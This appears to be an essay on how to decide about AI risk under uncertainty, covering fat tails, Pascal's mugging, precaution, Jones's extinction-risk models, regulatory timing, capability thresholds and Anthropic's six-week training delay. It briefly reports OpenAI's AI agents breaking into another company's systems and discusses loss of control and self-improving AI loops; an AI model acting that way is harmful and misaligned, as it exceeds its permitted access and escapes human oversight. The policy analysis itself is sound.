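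Weitzman also gave a reason to expect fat tails. Suppose the logarithm of future consumption follows a normal distribution, but we have to estimate its spread from past data. No finite amount of data can rule out a much larger spread, so our forecast has to follow Student's t-distribution, as Farmer and Lafond's forecasts of technology costs did. The chance of a very large fall in log consumption then shrinks only as a power of the fall's size, while the value of an extra dollar grows exponentially with it. Exponential growth eventually outpaces any power, so the amount we should give up today for one guaranteed extra unit of future consumption is infinite for any γ above zero. Weitzman called this the "dismal theorem".

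Nobody could follow that advice, and Weitzman didn't suggest it. To get a finite answer, he set a minimum level of consumption based on how much people would pay to avoid death. If a life is worth 100 years of consumption, the minimum is 1% of today's level, and if it is worth 1,000 years, the minimum is 0.1%. An extra dollar is worth 10,000 times as much at the first minimum as it is today, and a million times as much at the second. The answer therefore depends heavily on the minimum, and nobody knows what it should be. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the particular mathematics.

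Nordhaus replied in several papers, including *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (Nordhaus, 2011). An earlier draft on the same subject, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010), shows that if utility has no lower limit, as the theorem assumes, society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if its chance of hitting the Earth is 1 in 10^1,000,000. Nordhaus thinks it more realistic to treat the loss as extremely large but finite.

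Fat tails alone also don't make the expected loss infinite. If the chance of a fall in consumption follows a power law with exponent k, γ must be at least k + 1. Nordhaus estimated k from the worst economic declines in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. It was about 4 for disasters in general and 2.4 for the very worst, so γ would have to be above 3 even in the second case, while Weitzman considers 2 a plausible value. This evidence is reassuring about ordinary disasters but much less so about a global one, because a country in ruins can usually still trade with the rest of the world and receive aid from it.

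Nordhaus's other objection is that the theorem doesn't include any policies. If nothing we do can prevent the very worst outcomes, they shouldn't affect our choice. He suggests checking whether the best decision keeps changing as we consider rarer events. For example, planners might ban building within 100 metres of a fault after considering earthquakes that happen once a century. If including much rarer earthquakes hardly changes the distance, the far tail doesn't matter much. If the distance keeps growing, to 200 metres, then 400, then 1,000, there is no best policy. Nordhaus found no convincing real case like this, but he mentioned "robotic enslavement" among the possibilities that justify paying attention to tails.

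Jones's models avoid the infinity by setting the utility of death to zero, which makes extinction a finite loss. Weitzman's warning about unknown values still applies. If a life is worth $5 million instead of $10 million, the best share of GDP to spend on reducing the risk falls from 15.8% to 8.3%. If people also care about future generations as numerous as today's population, it rises to 29.5%.

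### Pascal's mugging

Maximizing expected value can lead to absurd choices even when every number is finite. Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, imagines an unarmed mugger who asks the philosopher Pascal for his wallet and promises a magical reward in return. Pascal thinks there is a one-in-10-quadrillion chance that the mugger can and will deliver. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion happy days. The expected reward is 100 happy days, and Pascal hands over the wallet. If Pascal's probability had been a trillion times lower, the mugger could have offered a trillion times more days.

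In *Counting on numbers*, Baumann (2009) replies that a promise can be less believable when the reward is bigger. Pascal reasons this way about money, since he thinks the mugger is much less likely to pay 20,000 livres than 100. If every tenfold increase in the reward makes the promise at least ten times less credible, the expected gain never rises. This is reasonable for money, but it's less clear why someone with magical powers would find a large reward harder to deliver than a small one. Pascal could also reply that keeping the wallet might have an equally small chance of bringing an equally large reward.

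The problem of how to weigh tiny probabilities doesn't depend on magic or on trusting a stranger. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%. Each further swap multiplies the years by 10 and the probability by 0.999, so each looks worth taking. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket is for 10^50,000 years but has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and the person dies that night.

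We can avoid an inconsistency in only three ways. We can say that the last ticket is better than a guaranteed year of life, which Beckstead and Thomas call "reckless". We can say that one of the swaps was a bad deal, which means that at some point no increase in the reward, however large, makes up for a tiny drop in its probability. They call this "timid". Or we can deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

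The simplest timid view is that value has an upper limit. But then how much good we can do depends on how close the universe already is to that limit. On this view, helping hundreds of millions of people out of poverty could be nearly worthless because wonderful things happened in distant galaxies long ago. Wilkinson (2020) makes a similar argument using ancient Egypt in *In defense of fanaticism*, and argues that avoiding recklessness (which he calls fanaticism) has severe drawbacks.

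Another timid view is to treat very small probabilities as zero, which the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in 1714. Monton defends a modern version called "Nicolausian discounting". Beckstead and Thomas point out that the rule depends on how finely we divide the outcomes. A 50% chance of ten happy years can be divided into countless slightly different decades, each with a tiny probability, and someone who ignored them all would see no value in the offer. They suggest solving this problem by ignoring only the best and worst ends of the distribution, except to break ties. But a risk below the cutoff still couldn't justify spending a cent, however terrible the outcome.

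Some philosophers look for a middle position. Christian Tarsney, according to a forum *Summary* of one of his papers, thinks people who dislike fanaticism should accept that some pairs of options have no ranking, so that neither taking the long shot nor refusing it is a mistake. That avoids the worst advice but gives little help to someone who has to choose.

### When a small probability is 1%

Most arguments about AI risk don't rely on probabilities anywhere near as small as the one in Pascal's mugging. Even the superforecasters' median of 0.38% for extinction from AI by 2100 is nearly 40 trillion times as high, and the AI experts' median was 3%. People who ignored probabilities of this size wouldn't insure their homes either. Jones's calculation also doesn't need an enormous reward, since it uses the same value per life as ordinary safety regulations. Someone can doubt that the risk is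 1%, but if it is, "Pascal's mugging" isn't a good objection to acting on it.

The objection has more force when someone combines a tiny probability with an enormous number of future people. If the future could contain 10^16 people, lowering the risk of extinction by one in 10 billion would save a million lives in expectation. Supporters of almost any project could then claim that it is worth more than a hospital, because nobody can rule out an effect that small. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub asks Pascal's descendant for a pint on the grounds that everyday actions have a minuscule chance of affecting humanity's future.

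Individual contributions are a harder case, because one person can change a global risk only slightly even if the risk is large. EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* compares working on such risks to voting, where one vote is very unlikely to decide the result. Suppose a million people each lower the risk of extinction by one in a billion. Together they lower it by 0.1 percentage points, which was worth $10,000 per person in the example above. If each of them ignored their own contribution because it was so small, all the benefit would be lost.

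Voting differs from Pascal's mugging because we have evidence that the action can work. We can estimate the chance that one vote decides an election from polls and past results. Nobody has measured how much an extra AI safety researcher lowers the risk of extinction, and some safety work could raise it by making powerful systems easier to sell. A donor who thinks the total risk is 5% could still be relying on a very speculative estimate of what a donation achieves.

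### Precaution and ruin

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb and his co-authors propose a different rule for risks that could cause irreversible ruin. Under this rule, nobody should take an action with a suspected risk of severe harm to public health or the environment worldwide unless scientists are nearly certain it is safe, and the people who propose the action must prove its safety.

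A repeated bet shows why the risk of ruin might need its own decision rule. Suppose that in each round a gambler has a 99% chance of gaining 10% and a 1% chance of losing everything. The expected gain is 8.9% per round, so after 100 rounds the gambler's expected fortune is about 5,000 times the original. But the gambler has a 63% chance of losing everything by then, and a more than 99% chance by round 500. The high average comes entirely from the cases in which the gambler never loses. Similarly, a society that keeps accepting small risks of extinction will probably die out eventually, even if each gamble looks worthwhile. The argument is weaker for a risk that people face only once, especially if the gain would make them safer afterwards.

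The principle doesn't require anyone to estimate a probability, so Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about such estimates don't count against it. But they put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict AI, and the principle reverses this. The two positions therefore lead to opposite decisions when the evidence is too weak to prove either case.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has objected that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid every option, including doing nothing. Banning a new drug might prevent serious side effects, but patients could die without it. Someone could use the principle to forbid developing AI, because it might be dangerous, or to forbid stopping, because AI might have cured fatal diseases. Weitzman likewise asked whether a precautionary reading of the dismal theorem would "freeze all progress if taken too literally".

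Taleb and his co-authors try to avoid "paranoia and paralysis" by applying the precautionary principle only to risks of ruin. The principle therefore doesn't cover the choice between a drug's side effects and an untreated disease, which are both terrible for patients but wouldn't end civilisation. This approach works when only one option threatens ruin, but it fails if both could. For example, AI might cause human extinction, but it might also prevent a pandemic that would otherwise cause it. We would then have to compare the two probabilities, which the principle was supposed to make unnecessary.

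### What delay would cost

AI's benefits could be extreme too, and caution means giving them up. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, working paper 2023, final version 2024) examines how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for those benefits. In its first model, AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year, and each year of using it brings a 1% chance of extinction. Jones made up the 1% for illustration.

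If the yearly risk of extinction from AI is 1% and γ is 1, the best plan is to use AI for 40 years, which raises consumption 55-fold and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, the best plan is to stop after four and a half years, with consumption 57% higher and a 4% chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2%, the best plan is not to use AI at all, for either value of γ.

In the second model, people face a one-off risk when they adopt AI. The table shows the highest risk they should accept, depending on γ and on what AI provides. The last two columns assume that AI also cuts the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, doubling life expectancy to 200 years.

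| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

When γ is 2, even infinite consumption would justify a risk of only 7.1%, because Jones's utility function has an upper limit. With today's consumption set to 1, the utility of consumption c is 7 − 1/c, where Jones chose the 7 to match US estimates of the value of life. Today's utility is therefore 6, and infinite consumption would raise it only to 7. If consumption would otherwise stay the same, the gamble is worthwhile only when the chance of death is below 1 in 7. But Jones assumes that consumption would grow by 2% a year without AI, which halves the benefit of the gamble and lowers the limit to 1 in 14, or 7.1%.

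With γ at 1 or below, utility has no upper limit, and people should accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption. Beckstead and Thomas describe this recklessness, and Jones finds it unappealing. When γ is 2, utility has an upper limit, which is the source of Jones's caution about AI. It has no lower limit unless we add one, and this is why Weitzman's losses can be infinite.

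The prospect of longer lives makes people much more willing to take the risk, because an extra year of life doesn't lose value as people get richer. For someone who cares only about surviving, a lower chance of dying from cancer can offset a higher chance of dying from AI. When Jones gives more weight to the distant future, the highest acceptable risk for infinite consumption with γ at 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI doesn't lengthen lives, but rises from 30% to 91% if it does. So caring about future generations can support either caution or haste, depending on whether AI would also help them live longer.

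The AI experts' median estimate of 3% is below the 4.9% limit for 10% growth with γ at 2, but above the 1.9% limit with γ at 3. So two people who agree on the risk and the benefits could reach opposite conclusions if one is moderately more risk-averse. The superforecasters' 0.38% is below every limit in the table, though that doesn't mean they should be indifferent to making AI safer.

Jones compares using AI with never using it, but people could also wait until it is safer. In the model with longer lives, an extra 0.5% of people die for each year of delay, or about 40 million worldwide. If we ignore economic growth and future generations, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than half a percentage point. The required reduction would be smaller in practice, because most people who die in a given year are old and lose fewer years of life than the average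 person would in an extinction.

Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 10% of the population. The two are equally dangerous to an individual, but many people think extinction is much worse because the survivors of the other disaster could rebuild and have descendants. People who hold this view should accept less risk than the table allows.

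## Whether to plan for fast growth and extreme outcomes

Suppose a rule about AI takes 18 months to enact, and legislators start work when some capability has reached a tenth of the level that worries them. A tenfold increase is about 3.3 doublings. With a doubling time of 7 months, the capability reaches the worrying level after 23 months, five months after the rule takes effect. With a doubling time of 4 months, it reaches that level after 13 months. The rule then takes effect nearly five months too late, when the capability is at more than twice the worrying level.

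In general, a rule that takes L months is ready in time only if work starts while the capability is below

2^(−L/D)

of the worrying level, where D is the doubling time in months. The table shows this fraction for three values of L.

| Time to enact | Doubling time of 7 months | Doubling time of 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 55% | 35% |
| 18 months | 17% | 4.4% |
| 36 months | 2.8% | 0.2% |

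With the faster trend, a three-year process has to begin when AI is at about 0.2% of the worrying level, and few voters or legislators would see a problem then. If legislators could enact rules in 9 months instead of 18, they could wait until AI reached 21% of that level instead of 4.4%. A government can therefore get much of the benefit of acting early by drafting rules and hiring experts in advance, without restricting anything yet.

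The calculation assumes that the growth rate stays the same, that danger begins at a definite level, and that the rule works from its first day. Its weakest assumption is that officials know both the present level and the worrying one. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of 3.6 doublings, or more than 14 months of growth at the faster rate. An official with that measurement couldn't tell whether there was over a year left or none. Legislators could also misjudge the worrying level. If it is half as high as they think, they lose one doubling, which on the 7-month trend turns a rule that is five months early into one that is two months late.

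### The case for acting early

The *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio chairs and about 30 governments support, describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. If they act on limited evidence, they may adopt rules that turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but waiting for strong evidence may leave them unprepared when a risk appears suddenly.

An invented example shows what the choice depends on. Preparing now costs $1 billion, and getting the same protection later costs $5 billion. There is a 10% chance that anyone will need it. If late action always worked, waiting would have an expected cost of only $0.5 billion, so waiting would be better even though late action costs five times as much. Now suppose that, if the protection is needed, there is a 30% chance that the warning comes too late and the harm is $50 billion. The expected cost of waiting is then

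10% × (70% × $5 billion + 30% × $50 billion) = $1.85 billion

and preparing early is better. So it isn't enough to show that early action is cheaper than late action. Most of the case rests on the chance that late action fails.

People who want early action think this chance is high. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models took four years to go from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at leading AI companies, while political institutions move very slowly. After employees of those companies published an open letter calling for the ability to slow development, thezvi argued in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that slowing down will require companies and governments to cooperate, and that they will be too late if they don't lay the groundwork in advance.

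The AI Futures Project wants much more than groundwork, and in July 2026 it proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) recommends that AI companies pause research as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. If China refuses any deal and races ahead, Lifland recommends that the companies resume as slowly as they can without losing. The group's forecasters thought AI would probably take over AI research in 2027, so very fast progress is their expected case.

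People who expect slower AI progress can still have reason to prepare for fast progress. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but he also gives about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion before 2029. A plan that works only if full automation arrives around 2040 would fail in that case.

### AI as normal technology

The best-known case against planning around extreme outcomes is Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. The essay compares AI to electricity and the internet, which they also consider "normal", so the word doesn't imply small effects. They expect people to stay in control of AI, and they expect its economic effects to take decades. They have also argued that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy.

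One argument that AI will affect society slowly separates three stages: researchers invent methods, companies turn those methods into products, and people and organisations adopt the products and change how they work. Different things limit the speed of each stage. METR's time horizons describe the first stage, and they could double every four months while hospitals, courts and factories change slowly. If the harm comes through adoption, a government may have far longer to prepare than the doubling time suggests.

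Adoption isn't always slow, though. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that although hospitals still have no good AI tools for predicting sepsis, 76% of doctors in one study had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Most did so without waiting for their institutions. This is a good counterexample to the idea that institutions control the pace of adoption. But a doctor who asks a chatbot for a second opinion has changed much less than a hospital that reorganises its work around AI, so the evidence doesn't refute the claim about the economy.

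Narayanan and Kapoor also don't rely on slow adoption when they discuss misuse. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they point out that an attacker can use a new capability immediately. The risk then depends on whether the capability helps attackers more than defenders, and on how well society can absorb the damage.

They object to meeting this threat with restrictions for several reasons. One is that if AI turns out to be a normal technology, its problems will be ones like inequality, which drastic measures against superintelligence would make worse. They think such problems deserve priority. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Austin ML Journal Club summarises the essay as saying that risks already familiar from earlier machine learning are more likely to materialise than speculative extinction scenarios.

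Another objection is that restrictions tend to spread. Governments could limit nuclear weapons because they need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no comparable bottleneck, its core techniques are public, and rivals match the best models within months. To keep a capability out of circulation, a government would have to restrict downloadable models, then paid access to other models, and perhaps the movement of researchers between countries. Narayanan and Kapoor fear a permanent expansion of state power over what people may build and publish. American controls on encryption software once led to a criminal investigation of a programmer, and courts and officials later rolled them back. But people accepted the expansion of surveillance powers in response to attacks with dynamite.

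Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Software companies dealt with internet worms by patching faster, testing automatically and paying people to report flaws, without having to restrict access to computers. For biological attacks, they recommend better screening of synthetic DNA orders and closer tracking of dangerous materials. These measures help whether or not an attacker uses AI. They would also keep working if a breakthrough made powerful models cheap to train, which would immediately defeat a policy that depended on keeping such models rare.

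Resilience is a strong answer to misuse, but it also requires acting early. Securing thousands of hospitals, schools and power companies could easily take longer than passing a law, so the formula above applies to it too. Narayanan and Kapoor call for this investment now, but admit that the US government is bad at work that needs many agencies to cooperate. They also concede that defences were inadequate for a time in the early internet era, when 15-year-olds could bring down major websites. Both sides therefore want early action but disagree about which kind.

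*AI as Normal Technology* has a bigger gap in its treatment of extreme outcomes. It describes what its authors see as the median outcome and gives no probabilities for others. It treats the usual conception of superintelligence as incoherent. If that is wrong, better hospital security would help much less against AI systems that could outwit the people defending the hospitals.

In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan defends the framework as correct unless there is a discontinuity, for example through AI that improves itself. In a later note on Anthropic's automation figures, Narayanan doesn't expect one soon. AI now writes nearly all the code at many software companies, yet they still need people, and the benefit to users is unclear. People do the work between well-defined tasks, which slows the process but keeps them in control. A closed loop in which AI builds its successors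 could remove that control, and Narayanan considers such a loop a better target for regulation than computing power or "superintelligence". Leading critics and supporters of planning for extremes thus agree on at least one target for regulation.

### Commitments that depend on test results

People can postpone the dispute by agreeing in advance on what evidence would justify action. A company can set a capability threshold and promise to stop or add certain safeguards if a model reaches it. Someone who expects slow progress can accept such a promise because it should require little of the company if progress is slow.

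Thresholds sometimes lead to action. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) reported that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in the company's safety framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI paused some of its model work. But OpenAI also mentioned the Hugging Face incident, in which its AI agents had broken into another company's systems, so we can't tell whether the threshold alone would have led to the pause.

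Thresholds work badly when the tests can't show that a model is below them. A company that wants to continue needs an upper limit on the model's ability, which comes from a test that the model mostly fails. A test that the model mostly passes gives only a lower limit.

In May 2026, METR estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Suppose a company had promised to stop development at 40 hours. The estimate is below that threshold and the top of the interval is above it, so the promise has to specify which one counts. The top is 3.4 times the estimate, or 1.8 doublings. If the time horizon doubles every four months, a rule that uses the top of the interval would stop development about seven months earlier than a rule that uses the estimate, with the same 40-hour threshold.

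The threshold also has to leave room for growth between tests. If a company tests its models every six months and the capability doubles every four months, the capability can grow 2.8-fold between tests. If the safeguards take another six months to build, the threshold has to be an eighth of the dangerous level. Companies that set it at the dangerous level will usually find out too late.

Even a well-chosen threshold depends on someone enforcing it. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post criticizing the latest version of Anthropic's safety policy, objects that the company uses the word "commitment" for things it can change later. The post also predicts that Anthropic would proceed if it had a strong competitor with weaker safeguards, as long as it thought its own were sufficiently better. Such a situation is likely, and a commitment would matter most then.

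A law could remove the company's discretion but would not improve the tests. Lifland supports giving the government power to block dangerous models, but expects disputes over judgement calls because the science of risk assessment is immature. For now, Lifland would rather cap the computing power companies use for AI research. Officials could enforce a cap without knowing how capable a model is, although they would need to check how companies use their computers.

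### Plans for many futures

A planner can also look for a plan that does tolerably well under every forecast, without choosing among them. One method compares the "regret" of each plan, which is how much more it costs in a given future than the best plan for that future. The planner then picks the plan whose largest regret is smallest. The costs in this table are invented.

| Plan | Slow progress | Current trend | Very fast progress | Largest regret |
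|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preparation | 0 | 10 | 100 | 85 |
| Preparation without restrictions | 3 | 5 | 40 | 25 |
| Strict limits now | 30 | 15 | 15 | 30 |

With no preparation, for example, very fast progress leads to a loss of 100. The best plan for that future has a loss of 15, so the regret is 85. Preparation has a lower maximum regret than any other plan, although it is the best plan only if the current trend continues. The method doesn't require probabilities, so it should appeal to people who distrust them.

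But the planner still has to estimate the costs. If preparation were a little less effective, so that its cost under very fast progress were 50 instead of 40, its regret would rise to 35 and the planner would choose strict limits. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably raise the cost of strict limits, and Lifland would raise the cost of the other options under very fast progress. Because this method ignores probabilities, adding one sufficiently terrible future to the table could also determine the choice, however unlikely that future was. Someone who trusts probabilities, and gives slow progress 20%, the current trend 30% and very fast progress 50%, would choose strict limits, at an expected cost of 18 compared with 22 for preparation.

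LawAI's *Radical Optionality* recommends preparing governments for a broad range of scenarios. It assumes that there is a real possibility that within ten years AI will change society as much as the industrial revolution did, that what such AI could do is deeply uncertain, and that a technology with such military importance will end up under some government oversight anyway. If the last assumption is right, a government without experts or information would still intervene, but hastily and badly. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026), by the policy analyst Brian Jackson, reaches a compatible conclusion from a different starting point, arguing for resilience and risk management as part of a strategy for competing with other countries.

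Another way to act under uncertainty is to choose steps that can be reversed. A company that delays publishing a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) can still publish them next month, but once it publishes them, it can't get them back from everyone who copied them. If both choices look about equally good, delaying is better because it keeps the other option open.

Laws are harder to reverse than they look, as the history of surveillance suggests, and an expiry date would help only if legislators didn't renew the law by habit. Delay can also cause irreversible losses, such as deaths from a disease that AI would have helped to cure. Some steps are mild enough for both camps to accept. Narayanan and Kapoor rank voluntary testing before release low on their scale of extraordinary measures and think it could, if done well, give defenders time to prepare.

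### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company had postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The company wanted to improve security and alignment (making a model behave as people intend) first. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no particular incident prompted the decision and that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

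In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that the risk of disaster from AI depends on how companies build it, and that the right choices can make the risk very small. He rejects the idea that AI development is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He opposes a full pause because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, AI's benefits are large, and he believes companies can build it safely. But he thinks companies need to slow down during the present stage.

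Amodei also wants a legal "speed limit". For 60 to 90 days after a company trained a much more capable model, it could not use that model to make future models more capable. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he prefers capability thresholds to caps on computing power but doesn't say what the thresholds should be.

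Lifland's group used its forecasting model to estimate how long each measure would delay dangerous capabilities. Delaying the training run would postpone them by a median of only two to three days, an estimate Lifland thinks is slightly too low. The table gives the estimates for the two waiting periods, assuming companies kept to them as AI took over more of the research.

| Waiting period for each new model | Delay until AI can do all AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
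|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

A single six-week delay can gain only two or three days because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime. Its staff can keep improving algorithms with the models they already have, and the January run can use whatever they find. A 14-day waiting period can gain more time because it recurs with every model and keeps the newest one out of the research, which slows the feedback loop.

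The exact numbers aren't very reliable. They are medians of wide distributions, and the estimate for 60–90 days generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. The recent speed-up at Anthropic had also surprised the group. But the conclusion that delaying one run gains little while research continues doesn't depend on the model's details.

The estimate also measures only when dangerous capabilities arrive. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to prevent theft of the model, or to find a flaw in its training, the delay could be worth far more than three days. Diario TI reports that the company moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and plans to add more than 100 others. It is not yet possible to say whether they will achieve much by January.

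Amodei calls a six-week delay "substantial" because the leading US companies are usually only a few months apart, and their lead over Chinese developers is rarely more than six to 12 months. Six weeks looks like a large part of a lead that short, but it looks tiny compared with the uncertainty in any forecast of when dangerous AI will arrive.

Many critics think Anthropic is doing far too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the company to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour. Häggström assumes that six more generations of models would lead to loss of control, so waiting 14 days per generation would delay it by at most 84 days. Lifland's figure of about four weeks for the later milestone is lower, probably because Häggström assumes no progress during the waits.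 Häggström wants Anthropic to stop without waiting for its rivals because, in Häggström's view, a company on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that. The argument is persuasive if Anthropic's own work creates the danger, but less so if competitors would reach the same point a few months later and take fewer precautions.

thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds no explanation of why Amodei believes that AI can be safe, or why he would notice in time if it couldn't. This is a serious omission, because Amodei's promise to stop depends on his noticing.

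Other critics fear the regulator more than the technology. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) that Amodei says a lot about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the officials who could shut it down. Le Pogam also expects the largest companies to write the rules and keep competitors out. On the first point, Le Pogam overlooks Amodei's call for a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary decisions, though a written procedure offers limited protection. The second point is harder to dismiss because Amodei's rules, while sparing smaller companies, would apply to any company that caught up with the leaders, and established firms can afford more lawyers.

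Others doubt that the delay means much. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check when training starts. Anthropic's October share prospectus had also disclosed a delay of more than a month as a risk to investors, and the company kept releasing products in the meantime. As the article accepts, the prospectus makes it more likely that the delay is real, because false statements to investors carry legal penalties. But it doesn't show how much the company lost by delaying. Embedded evaluators, outsiders with nearly the same access as employees, could check such claims, but thezvi reports that companies have so far given them less access than promised.

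A waiting period or a delay does little to slow the whole field if only one company adopts it. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown in September, but that President Trump rejected it and China's leader called it a "Cold War playbook". Freedom Bunker notes that Google released four new models between mid-October and 18 November. A federal law could bind all the American companies, but if it took 18 months from December 2026, it would take effect in mid-2028, after the date by which Lifland's group expects AI to be doing AI research without people.

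Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how much time safety work needs. A country that slows down alone can delay only by the length of its lead before others catch up, and Amodei puts that lead at six to 12 months at most. If a few extra months are enough to make AI safe, American rules could provide them. Lifland thinks many years are necessary. In that case, a slowdown would have to include China, because no American lead is that long.
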